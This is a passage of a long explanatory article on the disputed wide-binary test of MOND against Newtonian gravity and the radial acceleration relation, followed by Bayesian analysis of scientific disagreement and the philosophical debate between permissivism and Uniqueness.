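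One orbit at that distance takes about 850,000 years, so astronomers see only a snapshot of it. Gaia often measures motion across the sky to within a few tens of metres per second, but its errors for motion towards or away from the Earth are typically 1,000 metres per second, according to Saad and Ting (2025) in *High-Precision Differential Radial Velocities of C3PO Wide Binaries*. Most researchers therefore rely on statistics. They divide each pair's relative speed across the sky by the speed that Newton's law gives for a circular orbit at the observed separation. This ratio varies from pair to pair because orbits are elongated and astronomers see them from different angles. Its typical value should be about the same for close and wide pairs under Newton's law, but about a fifth higher for wide pairs under MOND.

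### One catalogue, opposite results

Serious testing of this prediction began when Gaia's third catalogue came out. *No Gravitational Anomaly in Wide Binaries from Forward Modeling of 3D Orbits* (Saad and Ting, 2026) gives two of the results: Kyu-Hyun Chae, an astronomer in Seoul, found a gravity boost of 1.43 ± 0.06 in 2023, and Xavier Hernandez and colleagues in Mexico found 1.5 ± 0.2 in 2024. *Estimator forensics for the wide-binary gravity test* (Boufourou, 2026) reports that in the same year as Hernandez's result, Indranil Banik and colleagues favoured Newton's law over MOND at 19σ. Benoit Famaey, who co-wrote the reviews of MOND with McGaugh and Durakovic, was one of Banik's co-authors, so hostility to MOND probably doesn't explain that result.

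All three groups started with the same public data but did not analyse the same stars. *Revisiting Data Quality Control and Multiple-star Modeling in Wide Binary Gravity Tests* (Chae and Yoon, 2026) compares Chae's sample with Banik's and with a later one by Charalambos Pittordis and colleagues, who also favoured Newtonian gravity.

| | Chae, 2023 | Banik and colleagues, 2024 | Pittordis and colleagues, 2025 |
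|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 19,716 | 11,865 before the cut on measurement error | 23,223 |
| Greatest distance from Earth (parsecs) | 200 | 250 | 300 |
| Separations | Close and wide pairs | Only 2,000 to 30,000 AU | Close and wide pairs |
| Stars passing by chance | Removed using a published probability | Left in and modelled | Left in and modelled |
| Hidden companions | Share estimated from close pairs | Share fitted together with gravity | Many removed; remaining share fitted |
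| Result | Boost of 1.43, over 5σ | Newton preferred, 19σ | Newton preferred |

The results cannot all be right, and chance alone would almost never produce such strong results in opposite directions. The σ figures do not account for the possibility that a group selected or modelled its stars badly.

#### Hidden companions

Some apparent pairs are really triples. A faint third star close to one of the other two swings it around and adds to its speed, which can look like stronger gravity. Chae estimates how common this is from close pairs, where accelerations are high and both theories predict nearly the same motion. That works if close and wide pairs have similar numbers of companions. Banik's sample contains no pairs close enough for this, so the group had to estimate the share of triples and the strength of gravity together. They could therefore mistake a real change in gravity for the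 effect of extra triples.

Different methods can give different triple shares even for the same stars. *Detection of Gravitational Anomaly at Low Acceleration* (Chae, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pittordis's group estimated a triple share of about 19 percent for its own sample, while Chae and Yoon got 10 percent, plus or minus 3, by using only close pairs. If there are fewer triples, more of the fast-moving pairs need another explanation. Telescopes can help settle the number. Chae, Lee and colleagues have taken sharp images of 390 wide binaries to look for faint companions.

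#### Cuts that change the answer

Banik's group excluded most pairs whose speed ratio had an error above 0.1. Chae and Yoon argue that this removes good data. Newton's law predicts lower speeds when the stars are far apart, so the same error in metres per second produces a larger error in the ratio. The cut therefore removes more pairs at the wide separations where MOND should matter.

The cut can also remove faster pairs first. For pairs 9,000 AU apart with 1.4 times the Sun's mass, the Newtonian circular speed is about 371 metres per second, so a measurement error of 35 metres per second contributes 0.094 to the error in the ratio. Uncertainty in the stars' mass adds more error for fast pairs than for slow ones. With the 6.8 percent mass uncertainty that Chae and Yoon use, a pair with a ratio of 0.4 has a total error of 0.095 and stays in the sample, while a pair with a ratio of 1.2 has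 an error of 0.103 and drops out. In Chae and Yoon's simulations, this made the typical ratio fall with distance even though the simulated stars obeyed Newton's law. With measurement errors of 20 metres per second, the cut caused almost no distortion.

A biased sample can still give an unbiased answer if researchers apply the same cut to the real stars and the simulated stars they compare them with. Chae and Yoon think their opponents did not allow for the bias. Boufourou, an independent researcher, used an error limit of 0.1 on Chae's published list of 81,088 pairs, applied every selection to both real and simulated stars, and found a boost of only 1.045. So the cut is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

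Banik's side also objects to how pairs are selected. In *A Quality Framework for Testing Gravity with Wide Binaries*, Cookson, Banik and colleagues (2026) point out that a signal resembling MOND appears in Banik's data when the analysis includes speed ratios up to 5, but disappears when the limit is 2.5. Bound pairs should not exceed about 1.4 under Newton's law or 1.7 under MOND, so the lower limit should not remove a real effect. The faster pairs are mostly triples or stars passing each other. In a clean sample within 130 parsecs, Cookson and colleagues found no such signal and judged Newton's law up to 1,500 times as likely as MOND. Chae and Yoon reply that this sample has only 61 pairs in the MOND range, and that a sample with about eight times as many shows the anomaly at more than 3σ.

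#### A possible numerical mistake

Chae and Yoon also say that Banik's group made a calculation error. Under one standard assumption about the shapes of orbits, Banik's group gave the median speed ratio under Newton's law as 0.64. Chae and Yoon get 0.55, and say that earlier papers by other groups, including one by Pittordis, agree with their figure. The difference is equivalent to multiplying gravity by about 1.37, which is almost as large as the effect in dispute. If the error affected the whole analysis, what Banik's group called Newtonian gravity would have been close to MOND.

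Cookson and colleagues acknowledge that Banik's group got a median of about 0.6, while their own is about 0.5. They do not think this affects their test, which looks for a rise between close and wide pairs and does not depend on the starting level. That is a good defence of their test, but it doesn't apply to the 19σ figure. Anyone who can simulate a few thousand Newtonian orbits could find out which median is correct.

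### When two pairs decide the result

Better measurements have not ended the disagreement. Chae, Lee and colleagues studied 36 wide binaries for which ground-based telescopes had measured the missing line-of-sight velocity. They found a gravity boost of 1.60. Two pairs accounted for most of the boost, because their stars are moving apart faster than the Newtonian escape speed. Without those pairs, the result corresponds to a boost of about 1.21, less than 2σ from Newton's law.

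Saad and Ting analysed the same 36 pairs and found a boost of 1.00, with a likely range of 0.81 to 1.24. They traced the difference to how each team estimates the true separation of two stars. Gaia precisely measures their separation across the sky, but not how much farther away one is than the other. Chae and colleagues calculate the true separation from the observed one for each possible orientation of the orbit. Saad and Ting start with possible orbits, using a distribution of sizes based on other surveys of wide binaries, and check which would produce the observed separation. When Saad and Ting switched to a method like Chae's and changed nothing else, their answer rose to 1.56.

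Saad and Ting tested their method on simulated stars that obeyed Newton's law, and it correctly found no boost in gravity. This is good evidence that the method does not produce a false boost. To show that it can detect a real one, they would need to test it on simulated stars with gravity stronger than Newton's law predicts.

Pasquini, Saglia and colleagues (2026), in *Orbital Parameters for 64 Wide Binary Systems*, tested whether Newtonian orbits could fit the observations. They could for 64 of 69 pairs. For the 27 of those 64 pairs with low accelerations, speeds were 0.98 times the Newtonian prediction, which corresponds to a gravity boost of 0.96. When two excluded pairs were put back at a referee's request, the speed factor rose to 1.17 and the gravity boost to about 1.37, nearly what MOND predicts.

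If Newton's law is correct, two stars moving faster than their escape speed are not a binary, and an astronomer should leave them out, but if MOND is correct, they may still be orbiting each other. An astronomer who excludes them because of their speed alone is therefore assuming the law being tested.

Astronomers can avoid this circular reasoning by finding other reasons to keep or exclude a pair. Pasquini and colleagues argue that the Galaxy's tides or passing stars have probably pulled apart the pairs they excluded, though the referee doubted that the stars in the two pairs in question were far enough apart for this. One of these pairs has a speed ratio of 2.23, too high even for MOND. When Pasquini and colleagues allowed for a small share of such outliers, the result was again consistent with Newton's law. They do not claim to have ruled out modified gravity, because an earlier estimate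 found that this would take at least 180 pairs. Chae and colleagues used images and repeated velocity measurements to argue that the pairs in their sample are genuine.

### What the two sides could check

Supporters of both theories accept that Newton's law predicts a gravity boost of 1 for these stars, and that the main versions of MOND predict about 1.4 for the widest pairs. They could therefore agree on what the wide binaries show even while disagreeing about MOND's overall merits. They currently disagree about the wide binaries too, and at least one side has made a mistake in selecting or modelling the stars. That dispute is about method and can be checked, unlike their disagreement about how much weight to give galaxies relative to cosmology.

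Simulations can test many of the disputed choices, because whoever creates the simulated stars knows the right answer. Boufourou tried three methods on the same artificial catalogues. When the stars obeyed Newton's law but 20 to 30 percent of the pairs had a hidden companion, a method resembling Chae's gave a false boost of 1.08 to 1.13, while the other two gave 1.04 or less. When Boufourou built in a boost of 1.4, all three found at least 1.26. These results favour the Newtonian side, but hidden companions explain at most about a third of the claimed effect in these simulations, and Boufourou did not run Chae's actual program.

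On balance, this work favours Newton's law. The claimed boost shrinks when researchers model the orbits differently or exclude a few very fast pairs, and Boufourou found little of it in Chae's own list. The 19σ claim deserves less trust than its size suggests until someone resolves the disputed median. If the boost turns out to be 1, that will be strong evidence against the versions of MOND that predict 1.4, but it will not show that dark matter exists. A confirmed boost of 1.4 would be a serious problem for general relativity, whether or not dark matter exists.

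Gaia's fourth catalogue became public on 2 December 2026. Boufourou expects its measurements of motion to be two to four times as precise, with three to five times as many usable pairs. Random error will then be so small that the choice of method will decide the answer. Boufourou therefore fixed the selection rules, methods and criteria for a verdict in July, and allowed for an inconclusive result if the methods disagree. No wide-binary test using the new catalogue seems to have appeared by 5 December. Chae's and Banik's groups could still agree on common rules and try them on simulated stars before publishing their results from the catalogue.

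## Calculate how far background assumptions move the verdict

Two scientists with the same evidence can disagree because they started with different credences or because they differ about how strongly the evidence supports each hypothesis. Probability theory separates these causes, and rough numbers are enough to estimate how much each contributes.

### Bayes' rule

The calculation uses Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes. It is simplest in terms of odds. Someone with a credence of 0.8 in one hypothesis and 0.2 in its only rival has odds of 4 to 1 for the first. P(E|H) stands for a likelihood, the probability of the evidence E if the hypothesis H is true. For two rival hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, the rule is

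odds after the evidence = [P(E|H₁) / P(E|H₂)] × odds before the evidence

The ratio in brackets is the Bayes factor. If the evidence is three times as probable under H₂ as under H₁, odds of 20 to 1 for H₁ fall to 6.7 to 1. Those odds equal a credence in H₁ of 6.7/7.7, or 0.87.

Only the ratio of the two likelihoods matters, so a hypothesis can make the evidence quite improbable and still gain from it, as long as its rival makes the evidence even less probable.

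### Auxiliary hypotheses and Duhem's problem

Few theories have a likelihood of their own. Newton's law implies nothing about the speed of gas in a galaxy until someone adds how much matter the galaxy contains and where it lies. If X stands for a possible set of auxiliary hypotheses, and exactly one of the sets is true, then

P(E|H) = Σ P(E|H, X) × P(X|H)

The likelihood of H is a weighted average of how probable the evidence would be if H and each X were true. The weights, which are background assumptions, are the probabilities of each X given H.

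For example, Newton's law makes flat rotation curves almost impossible if galaxies contain only visible matter, but almost certain if they have large dark matter halos of the right shape. An astronomer who thought such halos 1 percent likely before seeing the curves would have put the likelihood of flat curves under Newton's law at about 0.01, while a colleague who thought them 50 percent likely would have put it at about 0.5. The two could still have agreed completely about what Newton's law implies for any given galaxy.

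The formula also clarifies a problem that the French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem raised early in the twentieth century. An experiment tests a theory only in combination with auxiliary hypotheses. When the prediction fails, at least one premise is false, but we can't tell which from logic alone. Duerr and Wolf include assumptions about the accuracy and interpretation of the data among the premises that could be false. Flat rotation curves showed that Newton's law and the assumption that galaxies contain only visible matter could not both be true. Most astronomers gave up the assumption about matter, while Milgrom rejected Newton's law instead.

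Bayes' rule determines how much a failed prediction should change the probability of each premise, based on how probable each combination of premises was beforehand and how probable each combination made the evidence. Duhem's problem remains because people can still disagree about those probabilities, but they can say exactly which ones they disagree about and by how much.

### The radial acceleration relation

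The radial acceleration relation is a harder test for dark matter than flat rotation curves are. It is a tight relation between two accelerations that astronomers can work out at any point in a rotating galaxy. The observed acceleration, g_obs, is v²/r, with v taken from the rotation curve. The other, g_bar ("bar" is short for baryonic), is the acceleration that Newton's law gives for the visible stars and gas alone.

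McGaugh, Lelli and Schombert (2016), in *The Radial Acceleration Relation in Rotationally Supported Galaxies*, measured it with SPARC, a database of 175 disk galaxies. They removed ten galaxies seen nearly face-on, which makes rotation hard to measure, and twelve with lopsided rotation curves. That left 153 galaxies, with 2,693 points where the speed was accurate to 10 percent or better. They converted infrared starlight into mass using one mass-to-light ratio for every disk and a slightly higher one for central bulges, and did not adjust either ratio to fit individual galaxies.

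The points from all 153 galaxies lay close to a single curve:

g_obs = g_bar / (1 − e^(−√(g_bar/a0)))

At high accelerations the two quantities are equal, as Newton's law requires if dark matter contributes little there. At low accelerations the formula becomes √(a0 g_bar), which is Milgrom's rule. The only number fitted to the data was a0, which came out at 1.20 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared, with a random error of 0.02 × 10⁻¹⁰ and a possible systematic error of 0.24 × 10⁻¹⁰.

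The typical scatter around the curve was 0.13 dex, which is a factor of 10^0.13, or about 1.35, in acceleration and 1.16 in speed. For the large spiral in the earlier example, the curve gives a speed of 188 kilometres per second at 30 kiloparsecs, compared with 93 from Newton's law with visible matter alone. About two-thirds of measurements of such galaxies should fall between 162 and 219 kilometres per second.

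McGaugh and colleagues estimated that errors in distance, tilt, speed and stellar mass would by themselves produce a scatter of 0.12 dex, so the intrinsic scatter (real variation between galaxies) must be small. Overlooked errors could not have created this result, because they make intrinsic scatter look larger than it is.

Milgrom (2016) says in *MOND impact on and of the recently updated mass-discrepancy-acceleration relation* that this was not a new discovery. MOND had predicted the relation, and astronomers had been plotting versions of it since Sanders did so in 1990. McGaugh and colleagues listed three possible explanations but found none entirely satisfactory: new laws of motion or gravity, the ordinary process of galaxy formation, and new physics that makes dark matter respond to visible matter.

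### Evidence for a law of nature

Desmond (2025), in *Modified Newtonian Dynamics*, considers the relation the best evidence for MOND. Much of the scatter comes from uncertainty about each galaxy's distance, tilt and stellar mass. Estimating these together with the relation leaves an intrinsic scatter of 0.034 dex, or about 8 percent in acceleration. The relation also passes four tests that Desmond thinks a fundamental relation should pass. No other property of a galaxy predicts the remaining deviations, no other combination of the galaxies' dynamical properties gives a tighter link, the relation can account for the other known patterns in their motions, and no other relation passes these first three tests.

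The pattern also seems to extend far beyond the visible galaxy. Astronomers can measure gravity there by averaging, over many foreground galaxies, how slightly each bends the light from more distant ones. Desmond reports that the rotation curves inferred from these measurements stay flat out to about a million parsecs, much farther than they should with standard halos.

*Cusps, cores, and one acceleration* (2026) keeps all 175 SPARC galaxies and finds a scatter of 0.144 dex across 2,803 points, no more than measurement errors could produce. Standard dark matter halos can match the relation only if their concentrations vary from galaxy to galaxy in a way that differs from ΛCDM expectations.

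The relation is less tidy in an independent sample of 130 galaxies, which a South African radio telescope detected by their hydrogen. Vărăsteanu, Jarvis and colleagues (2026), in *MIGHTEE-HI / LADUMA*, estimated how the ratio of stellar mass to light changes within each galaxy and found an intrinsic scatter of 0.096 dex, or about 25 percent, which is clearly above zero. An exact law would have no intrinsic scatter in isolated galaxies, but they still think the relation may be fundamental because unrecognised errors could account for the scatter they measured.

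Their value of a0 is also less stable than a constant of nature should be. It is 1.50 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the whole sample, but 1.80 × 10⁻¹⁰ for galaxies in which two ways of measuring starlight agree and 1.31 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the rest. Vărăsteanu and colleagues attribute this difference of about 5σ mainly to how they modelled visible matter. If they are right, the difference doesn't count against MOND, but it shows that the measured value depends on auxiliary hypotheses.

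### Evidence for a product of galaxy formation

In ΛCDM, the relation has to result from a long and partly random history in which galaxies merge, gas cools and stars explode. The main candidate explanation is feedback, the energy that stars and black holes return to the surrounding gas. Feedback moves the gas, which changes the gravity that holds the dark matter in place, and so could link the distributions of ordinary and dark matter.

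*Feedback driven interactions between dark and luminous matter*, a 2026 study of 31 simulated galaxies, gives this idea some support. Galaxies that formed stars vigorously drew their dark matter inwards, while those that formed stars more gently developed larger disks and pushed it outwards. Both kinds of galaxy ended up with the same tight link between the size of the disk and the size of the dark matter's core region. Gravity was the only force acting between the dark and luminous matter.

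*Atomic hydrogen in z=0 galaxies in the COLIBRE simulations* (2026) tests another pattern, the baryonic Tully-Fisher relation, which connects a galaxy's total visible mass with its rotation speed. In MOND, the relation is v⁴ = GMa0. The simulations match the observed average and the spread around it, except in the most massive galaxies. This is a substantial success for ΛCDM, but the relation is an easier test than the radial acceleration relation because each galaxy supplies one speed rather than a whole rotation curve.

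The full relation has been harder to reproduce. Vărăsteanu and colleagues call the results mixed, because several simulations produce a broadly similar relation but may not match its exact shape and small scatter. *The Radial Acceleration Relation in Galaxies and Clusters*, a 2026 paper, explores how the relation might emerge from an interplay between dark and visible matter, but says that a full explanation would need a detailed account of how the two evolve together. McGaugh, on Triton Station, calls the hope that better feedback simulations will succeed an "unobtainable chimera".

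The best recent evidence that the relation is not a law comes from very small galaxies. Júlio, Read and colleagues analysed 12 dwarf galaxies in *The radial acceleration relation at the EDGE of galaxy formation* (2025). Most were satellites of the Milky Way, with visible masses from about 10,000 to 30 million times the Sun's. All but Fornax had higher accelerations than the relation predicts. Under MOND, the Milky Way's pull can make satellites depart from the relation, but it should lower their accelerations.

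Two of these satellites, Draco and Carina, are especially hard for MOND to explain. They have similar amounts and distributions of visible matter and follow similar orbits, yet their internal accelerations differ. ΛCDM has a possible explanation. Draco stopped forming stars early, while Carina had repeated bursts of star formation, and feedback from those bursts could have thinned out its dark matter.

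Six simulated dwarfs in a ΛCDM universe lie above the relation, much like the real ones. The comparison is imperfect because the simulated galaxies are isolated, they vary less than the observed ones, and none resembles Fornax. One of the real dwarfs has only 14 stars with measured speeds, although leaving out the four faintest galaxies does not change the overall result. Júlio and colleagues have good evidence against a single relation that covers every galaxy, but they have not explained why larger galaxies follow one so closely.

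### Scientists A and B

Scientists A and B are invented, and so are all their numbers. For simplicity, both assume that either dark matter or modified gravity is correct, but not both. They consider one piece of evidence, the radial acceleration relation in large disk galaxies.

Scientist A starts with odds of 20 to 1 for dark matter, a credence of 0.95. A gives the relation a probability of 0.3 if dark matter exists and 0.9 if gravity is modified. The Bayes factor is 0.3/0.9, or one-third, so A's odds fall to 6.7 to 1, a credence of 0.87.

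Scientist B starts with odds of 2 to 1 for dark matter, a credence of 0.67. B also gives the relation a probability of 0.9 under modified gravity, but only 0.02 under dark matter. The Bayes factor for dark matter is 1/45, so B's odds become 22.5 to 1 against it and B's credence falls to 0.04.

Both first thought dark matter was more likely and then moved towards modified gravity, but only one ended up favouring it. Swapping their inputs one at a time shows why.

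| Credence in dark matter after the evidence | Likelihood of 0.3 under dark matter | Likelihood of 0.02 under dark matter |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds of 20 to 1 | 0.87 (scientist A) | 0.31 |
| Prior odds of 2 to 1 | 0.40 | 0.04 (scientist B) |

If B adopted A's likelihood, B's credence in dark matter would be 0.40. If A adopted B's likelihood, A's credence would be 0.31. Neither change alone would make them agree.

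How much of the 0.83 gap in credence comes from the prior and how much from the likelihood depends on which one B changes first. If B adopts A's likelihood first, that closes 0.36 of the gap, and adopting A's prior closes the remaining 0.47. In the opposite order, the prior closes 0.27 and the likelihood 0.56. With odds, the order doesn't matter. A's final odds are 150 times B's, with a factor of 10 from the priors and 15 from the likelihoods. So the disagreement about what dark matter would lead one to expect matters slightly more than the disagreement about how plausible it was at the start.

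Their priors alone could still lead A and B to opposite conclusions. Suppose they agreed on the likelihood under dark matter. A would still favour dark matter at any value above 0.045, but B would favour it only above 0.45. Between those values, they would favour different theories while agreeing about the strength of the evidence. Uniqueness and permissivism differ on whether both could then be rational.

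The likelihoods also depend on what A and B count as the evidence. If it is only that visible matter and observed acceleration are closely correlated, 0.02 looks much too low, because ΛCDM simulations regularly produce such a correlation. If it is that the two follow a single curve with an intrinsic scatter of 0.034 dex and no pattern in the residuals, 0.3 looks high, because no simulation has clearly reproduced all of that. A and B should agree on a description of the evidence before they compare likelihoods. Otherwise, part of their disagreement may only be about what they mean by "the evidence".

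### Why A and B give different likelihoods

A and B might disagree about a single auxiliary hypothesis, that feedback ties dark matter closely to visible matter in most large galaxies. They could agree that, if dark matter exists, the relation had a probability of 0.5 with this tie and 0.01 without it. Suppose A thinks the tie 60 percent likely, given dark matter, and B thinks it 2 percent likely. The formula gives

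A: 0.60 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.01 ≈ 0.30

B: 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01 ≈ 0.02

Applying Bayes' rule to each combination of hypotheses shows how the two scientists deal with Duhem's problem.

| Combination | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark matter, with a close tie | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Dark matter, without a close tie | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Modified gravity | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.96 |

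A and B both nearly rule out dark matter without a close tie. A keeps dark matter and concludes that feedback must create the tie, while B gives up dark matter. The observation also makes A 99 percent sure, up from 60 percent, that if dark matter exists, the tie is close. If better simulations then showed that feedback could not produce a close tie, A could not return to the earlier calculation and keep a credence of 0.87 in dark matter.

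Modified gravity has auxiliary hypotheses too. The likelihood of 0.9 assumes that the modification resembles MOND. Theories designed only to explain the universe's accelerating expansion would not make galaxies follow this relation. If A and B assigned half of their credence in modified gravity to such theories, and gave those theories a likelihood of 0.01, the overall likelihood for modified gravity would fall to about 0.46. A's final credence in dark matter would then be 0.93, and B's would be 0.08. Both would be slightly more confident in dark matter than before, but they would still disagree almost as much.

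MOND also needs an interpolating function to describe the change from Newton's law to Milgrom's rule, and different observations favour different functions. The SPARC galaxies favour a gradual change. With such a function, MOND predicts that the Milky Way's gravity measurably disturbs Saturn's orbit, but tracking of the Cassini spacecraft in orbit around Saturn revealed no such effect. Desmond puts the conflict at about 9σ, and Vărăsteanu and colleagues, citing more recent work, put it at about 15σ.

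The new sample of 130 galaxies favours a sharper change, which would remove the conflict. But Vărăsteanu and colleagues point out that, if MOND is right, this would suggest a systematic error in the SPARC analysis. A MOND advocate who relies on the sharper change must therefore be less confident in the SPARC data, which made the relation famous. A likelihood of 0.9 may be reasonable for the relation alone, but it would be too high for the relation and Saturn's orbit together unless someone finds an independent reason to prefer the sharper change.

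### How one observation can push people apart

A and B both moved towards modified gravity, but by very different amounts. An observation can also move two people in opposite directions, making each more confident in their original opinion. Psychologists call this belief polarization and have often treated it as a sign of irrationality. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, show that Bayes' rule sometimes requires it.

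They give the example of two people who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and see that White is winning. One thinks Smith is playing White and concludes that Smith is the better player. The other thinks Smith is playing Black and concludes that Jones is better. The two observers agree about the position and about what a strong position shows, but they reach opposite conclusions because they hold different auxiliary hypotheses about who is playing White.

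Jern and colleagues apply the idea to a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one suggesting that the penalty deters crime and one suggesting that it does not. Each group became more convinced of its original view. Bayes' rule could produce this result if both groups thought that most experts disagreed with them, and that research is less reliable when the experts are wrong.

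In their model, Alice has a credence of 0.8 that the death penalty deters crime and 0.2 that most experts agree that it does. Bob's two credences are the reverse. Both assume that a study has a 90 percent chance of reaching the right answer if most experts are right, and a 50 percent chance if they are wrong. A given pair of contradictory results then has a 25 percent chance of occurring if the experts are wrong and a 9 percent chance if they are right, so seeing such a pair makes both Alice and Bob more confident that the experts are wrong. Alice's credence in deterrence rises from 0.80 to 0.88 because she suspects that the experts wrongly deny it. Bob's falls from 0.20 to 0.12 because he suspects that they wrongly accept it. Jern and colleagues claim only that the experiment's result does not prove the participants irrational, not that the participants reasoned this way.

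Someone's confidence in a hypothesis rises if their Bayes factor for it is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. People who agree on both likelihoods have the same Bayes factor, so they must move in the same direction, whatever their priors. To move in opposite directions, they need to disagree about something else that affects the evidence, such as who is playing White.

Astronomers could be in this position over whether a0 changes with time. Vărăsteanu and colleagues mention a 2026 study by Ciocan and colleagues that found higher values of a0 in galaxies seen as they were several billion years ago. *Is the acceleration scale of the radial acceleration relation tracking the cosmic expansion rate?* (2026) uses those measurements to explore whether a0 follows the universe's expansion rate, which was higher in the past. Such a rise would count against MOND if a0 is a fixed constant, but MOND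 would predict it if a0 is tied to cosmic expansion.

C and D are two more invented scientists. C has a credence of 0.6 in MOND and thinks that, if MOND is true, a0 is 80 percent likely to follow the expansion. D has a credence of 0.3 in MOND and thinks this only 10 percent likely. Both give the rise a probability of 0.9 if MOND is true and a0 follows the expansion, 0.1 if MOND is true and a0 is fixed, and 0.4 if dark matter is responsible. The probability of the rise under MOND is then 0.74 for C and 0.18 for D. After learning of the rise, C's credence in MOND increases from 0.60 to 0.74, and D's falls from 0.30 to 0.16.

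Astronomers have not yet settled whether a0 really changes. Vărăsteanu and colleagues found no significant change in the much nearer galaxies they studied. When they added the SPARC galaxies as a baseline, a0 seemed to increase with distance at 5σ. When they then changed one background assumption, using a single ratio of stellar mass to light throughout, a0 seemed to decrease with distance at about 6σ.

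Danenberg (2025) found in *Bayesian Polarization* that evidence linking two questions can also drive people apart. For instance, one physicist might have a credence of 0.6 that modified gravity explains galaxy rotation and 0.6 that it explains the accelerating expansion. Another might have 0.4 for each, and both might treat the two questions as independent. If they learned only that modified gravity explains both or neither, the first physicist's credence would rise to 0.69 on both questions and the second's would fall to 0.31. This is another possible reason why opinions on the two questions were correlated in the survey of physicists, although the survey did not test it.

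Bayes' rule doesn't justify every case of polarization. When Jern and colleagues chose probabilities at random in models that allowed polarization, people's beliefs moved apart in only about 5 to 12 percent of trials. *Belief patterns with information processing* (2024) also finds that polarization is less likely than not.

Anyone who follows Bayes' rule must also expect their credence after an observation to equal, on average, their credence before it. C's credence in MOND would rise to 0.74 if astronomers confirmed the increase in a0 and fall to 0.39 if they ruled it out. Weighted by how likely C thinks each result is, the average is 0.60, which is C's current credence. A scientist who expects to become more confident in a theory whatever the telescopes find is not following Bayes' rule.

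## Decide whether one body of evidence can permit two answers

Bayes' rule determines how scientists A and B should update their credences on the radial acceleration relation, but not which credences they should start with. They began with different odds for dark matter, and A gave feedback a 60 percent chance of tying dark matter closely to visible matter, while B gave it 2 percent. If their earlier evidence allowed only one set of starting credences, at least one of them started with the wrong ones. If it allowed both sets, they may have reached credences of 0.87 and 0.04 without either making a mistake.

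In *Are You Now, Or Have You Ever Been, An Impermissivist?*, Horowitz, Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2023) count more than 80 philosophy papers on permissivism since White's in 2005. Horowitz and Dogramaci defend Uniqueness, while Schoenfield defends permissivism.

### Versions of permissivism

Permissivism is much easier to defend about credence than about belief. Uniqueness about credence requires a single exact number for every claim and every body of evidence. Smith asks whether there is only one rational credence that scientists will bring back the Tasmanian tiger before 2035. Uniqueness about belief requires only that the evidence settle whether to believe, disbelieve or suspend judgement.

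Two views soften the demand for an exact number. Titelbaum and Kopec, in *Plausible Permissivism*, describe a view on which the evidence might support a credence of exactly 0.7, but a person could rationally hold any credence close to it, since nobody can work out the right figure to many decimal places. *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* mentions another option, on which the one rational attitude is an imprecise credence, a range that includes both A's and B's figures. A and B would then both have been more precise than their evidence justified.

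Most permissivists hold only that two people with the same evidence can rationally reach different answers (interpersonal permissivism). A few also hold that a single person can have more than one rational option (intrapersonal permissivism). Permissivists also disagree about whether people can rationally keep their answer while knowing that their evidence permits another. The view that they can is called "acknowledged" permissivism.

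Moderate permissivism allows one person to believe a claim while another with the same evidence suspends judgement, and extreme permissivism allows the second person to believe the claim is false. Willard-Kyle (2016) defends the extreme view in *Do Great Minds Really Think Alike?*, and Tokhadze (2022) argues against it in *Extreme Permissivism Revisited*. A and B can both be reasonable only if something close to the extreme view is right, because their credences of 0.87 and 0.04 are too far apart to approximate the same number.

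### Why a single answer can seem too strict

Suppose someone sees one black raven after another. If Uniqueness about belief is true, there is an exact number of ravens at which it becomes rational to believe that all ravens are black. Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, doubts that reasoning well could reveal that the number is, say, 28. General principles such as "infer the best explanation" are too loose to determine an exact number. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to find rules precise enough to fix a credence for any evidence, but the project failed.

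Titelbaum and Kopec use an example from the philosopher Patrick Suppes to show that someone who rejects Uniqueness can still reject absurd starting points. In 1956 Suppes imagined a man who had bought grapes at the same shop fifteen times and never got rotten ones. Suppes thought it would be unreasonable for this man to start with a probability of 2/3 that the next grapes were rotten, but was not prepared to say which probability would be best.

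Many people also find it obvious that reasonable experts can disagree. The philosopher Gideon Rosen gave the example of palaeontologists who disagree about what killed the dinosaurs. Defenders of Uniqueness can reply that the experts have slightly different evidence, as White said of jurors. Schoenfield answers that what palaeontologists know about dinosaurs comes mostly from books and papers, which they can easily share. If every difference in experience counted, knowing the layout of grocery stores in Ohio might be relevant evidence about dinosaurs, and nobody could tell which of two people was better informed. A better reason to distrust the intuition, which Smith credits to Nathan Ballantyne, is that philosophers usually describe the people in such examples as careful and competent. Readers may therefore be judging that these people are generally rational, not that both are rational about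 this particular question.

In *Permissivism, Underdetermination, and Evidence*, Elizabeth Jackson and Greta LaFore compare permissivism with the underdetermination of theories, the idea that evidence can fail to settle which theory scientists should believe. Global underdetermination is the controversial claim that this is true of every theory, even given all possible evidence. Transient underdetermination, which few philosophers of science doubt occurs, means only that the evidence now available fails to settle some questions. For example, palaeontologists with the same fossils disagree about whether the plates and spikes on Stegosaurus controlled its temperature, protected it or helped members of the species recognise each other.

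But transient underdetermination does not by itself make Uniqueness false. If the fossils favour none of the three explanations, the only rational response might be to suspend judgement, or to give each a credence of about a third. Permissivists must also claim that someone may rationally believe one of the explanations. Similarly, simulations have not settled how closely feedback and dark matter are linked, but this does not show that credences of 60 percent and 2 percent in a close link are both rational.

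The philosopher Matthew Kopec has a more direct counterexample. A scientist with a reliable mind-reading machine will put a cat in a box if and only if you come to believe, within five minutes, that she will. Whichever belief you form will be true, so Kopec thinks either would be rational. A defender of Uniqueness could still recommend suspending judgement. Even if the example works, it doesn't apply to dark matter, because whether a galaxy has a dark matter halo doesn't depend on what anyone believes.

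### Does evidence point only one way?

Richard Feldman and White both used the following argument for Uniqueness. Believing a claim is rational only if the evidence supports it. The same evidence cannot support both a claim and its denial, because whatever counts in favour of one counts equally against the other. So the same evidence cannot make belief rational for one person and disbelief rational for another.

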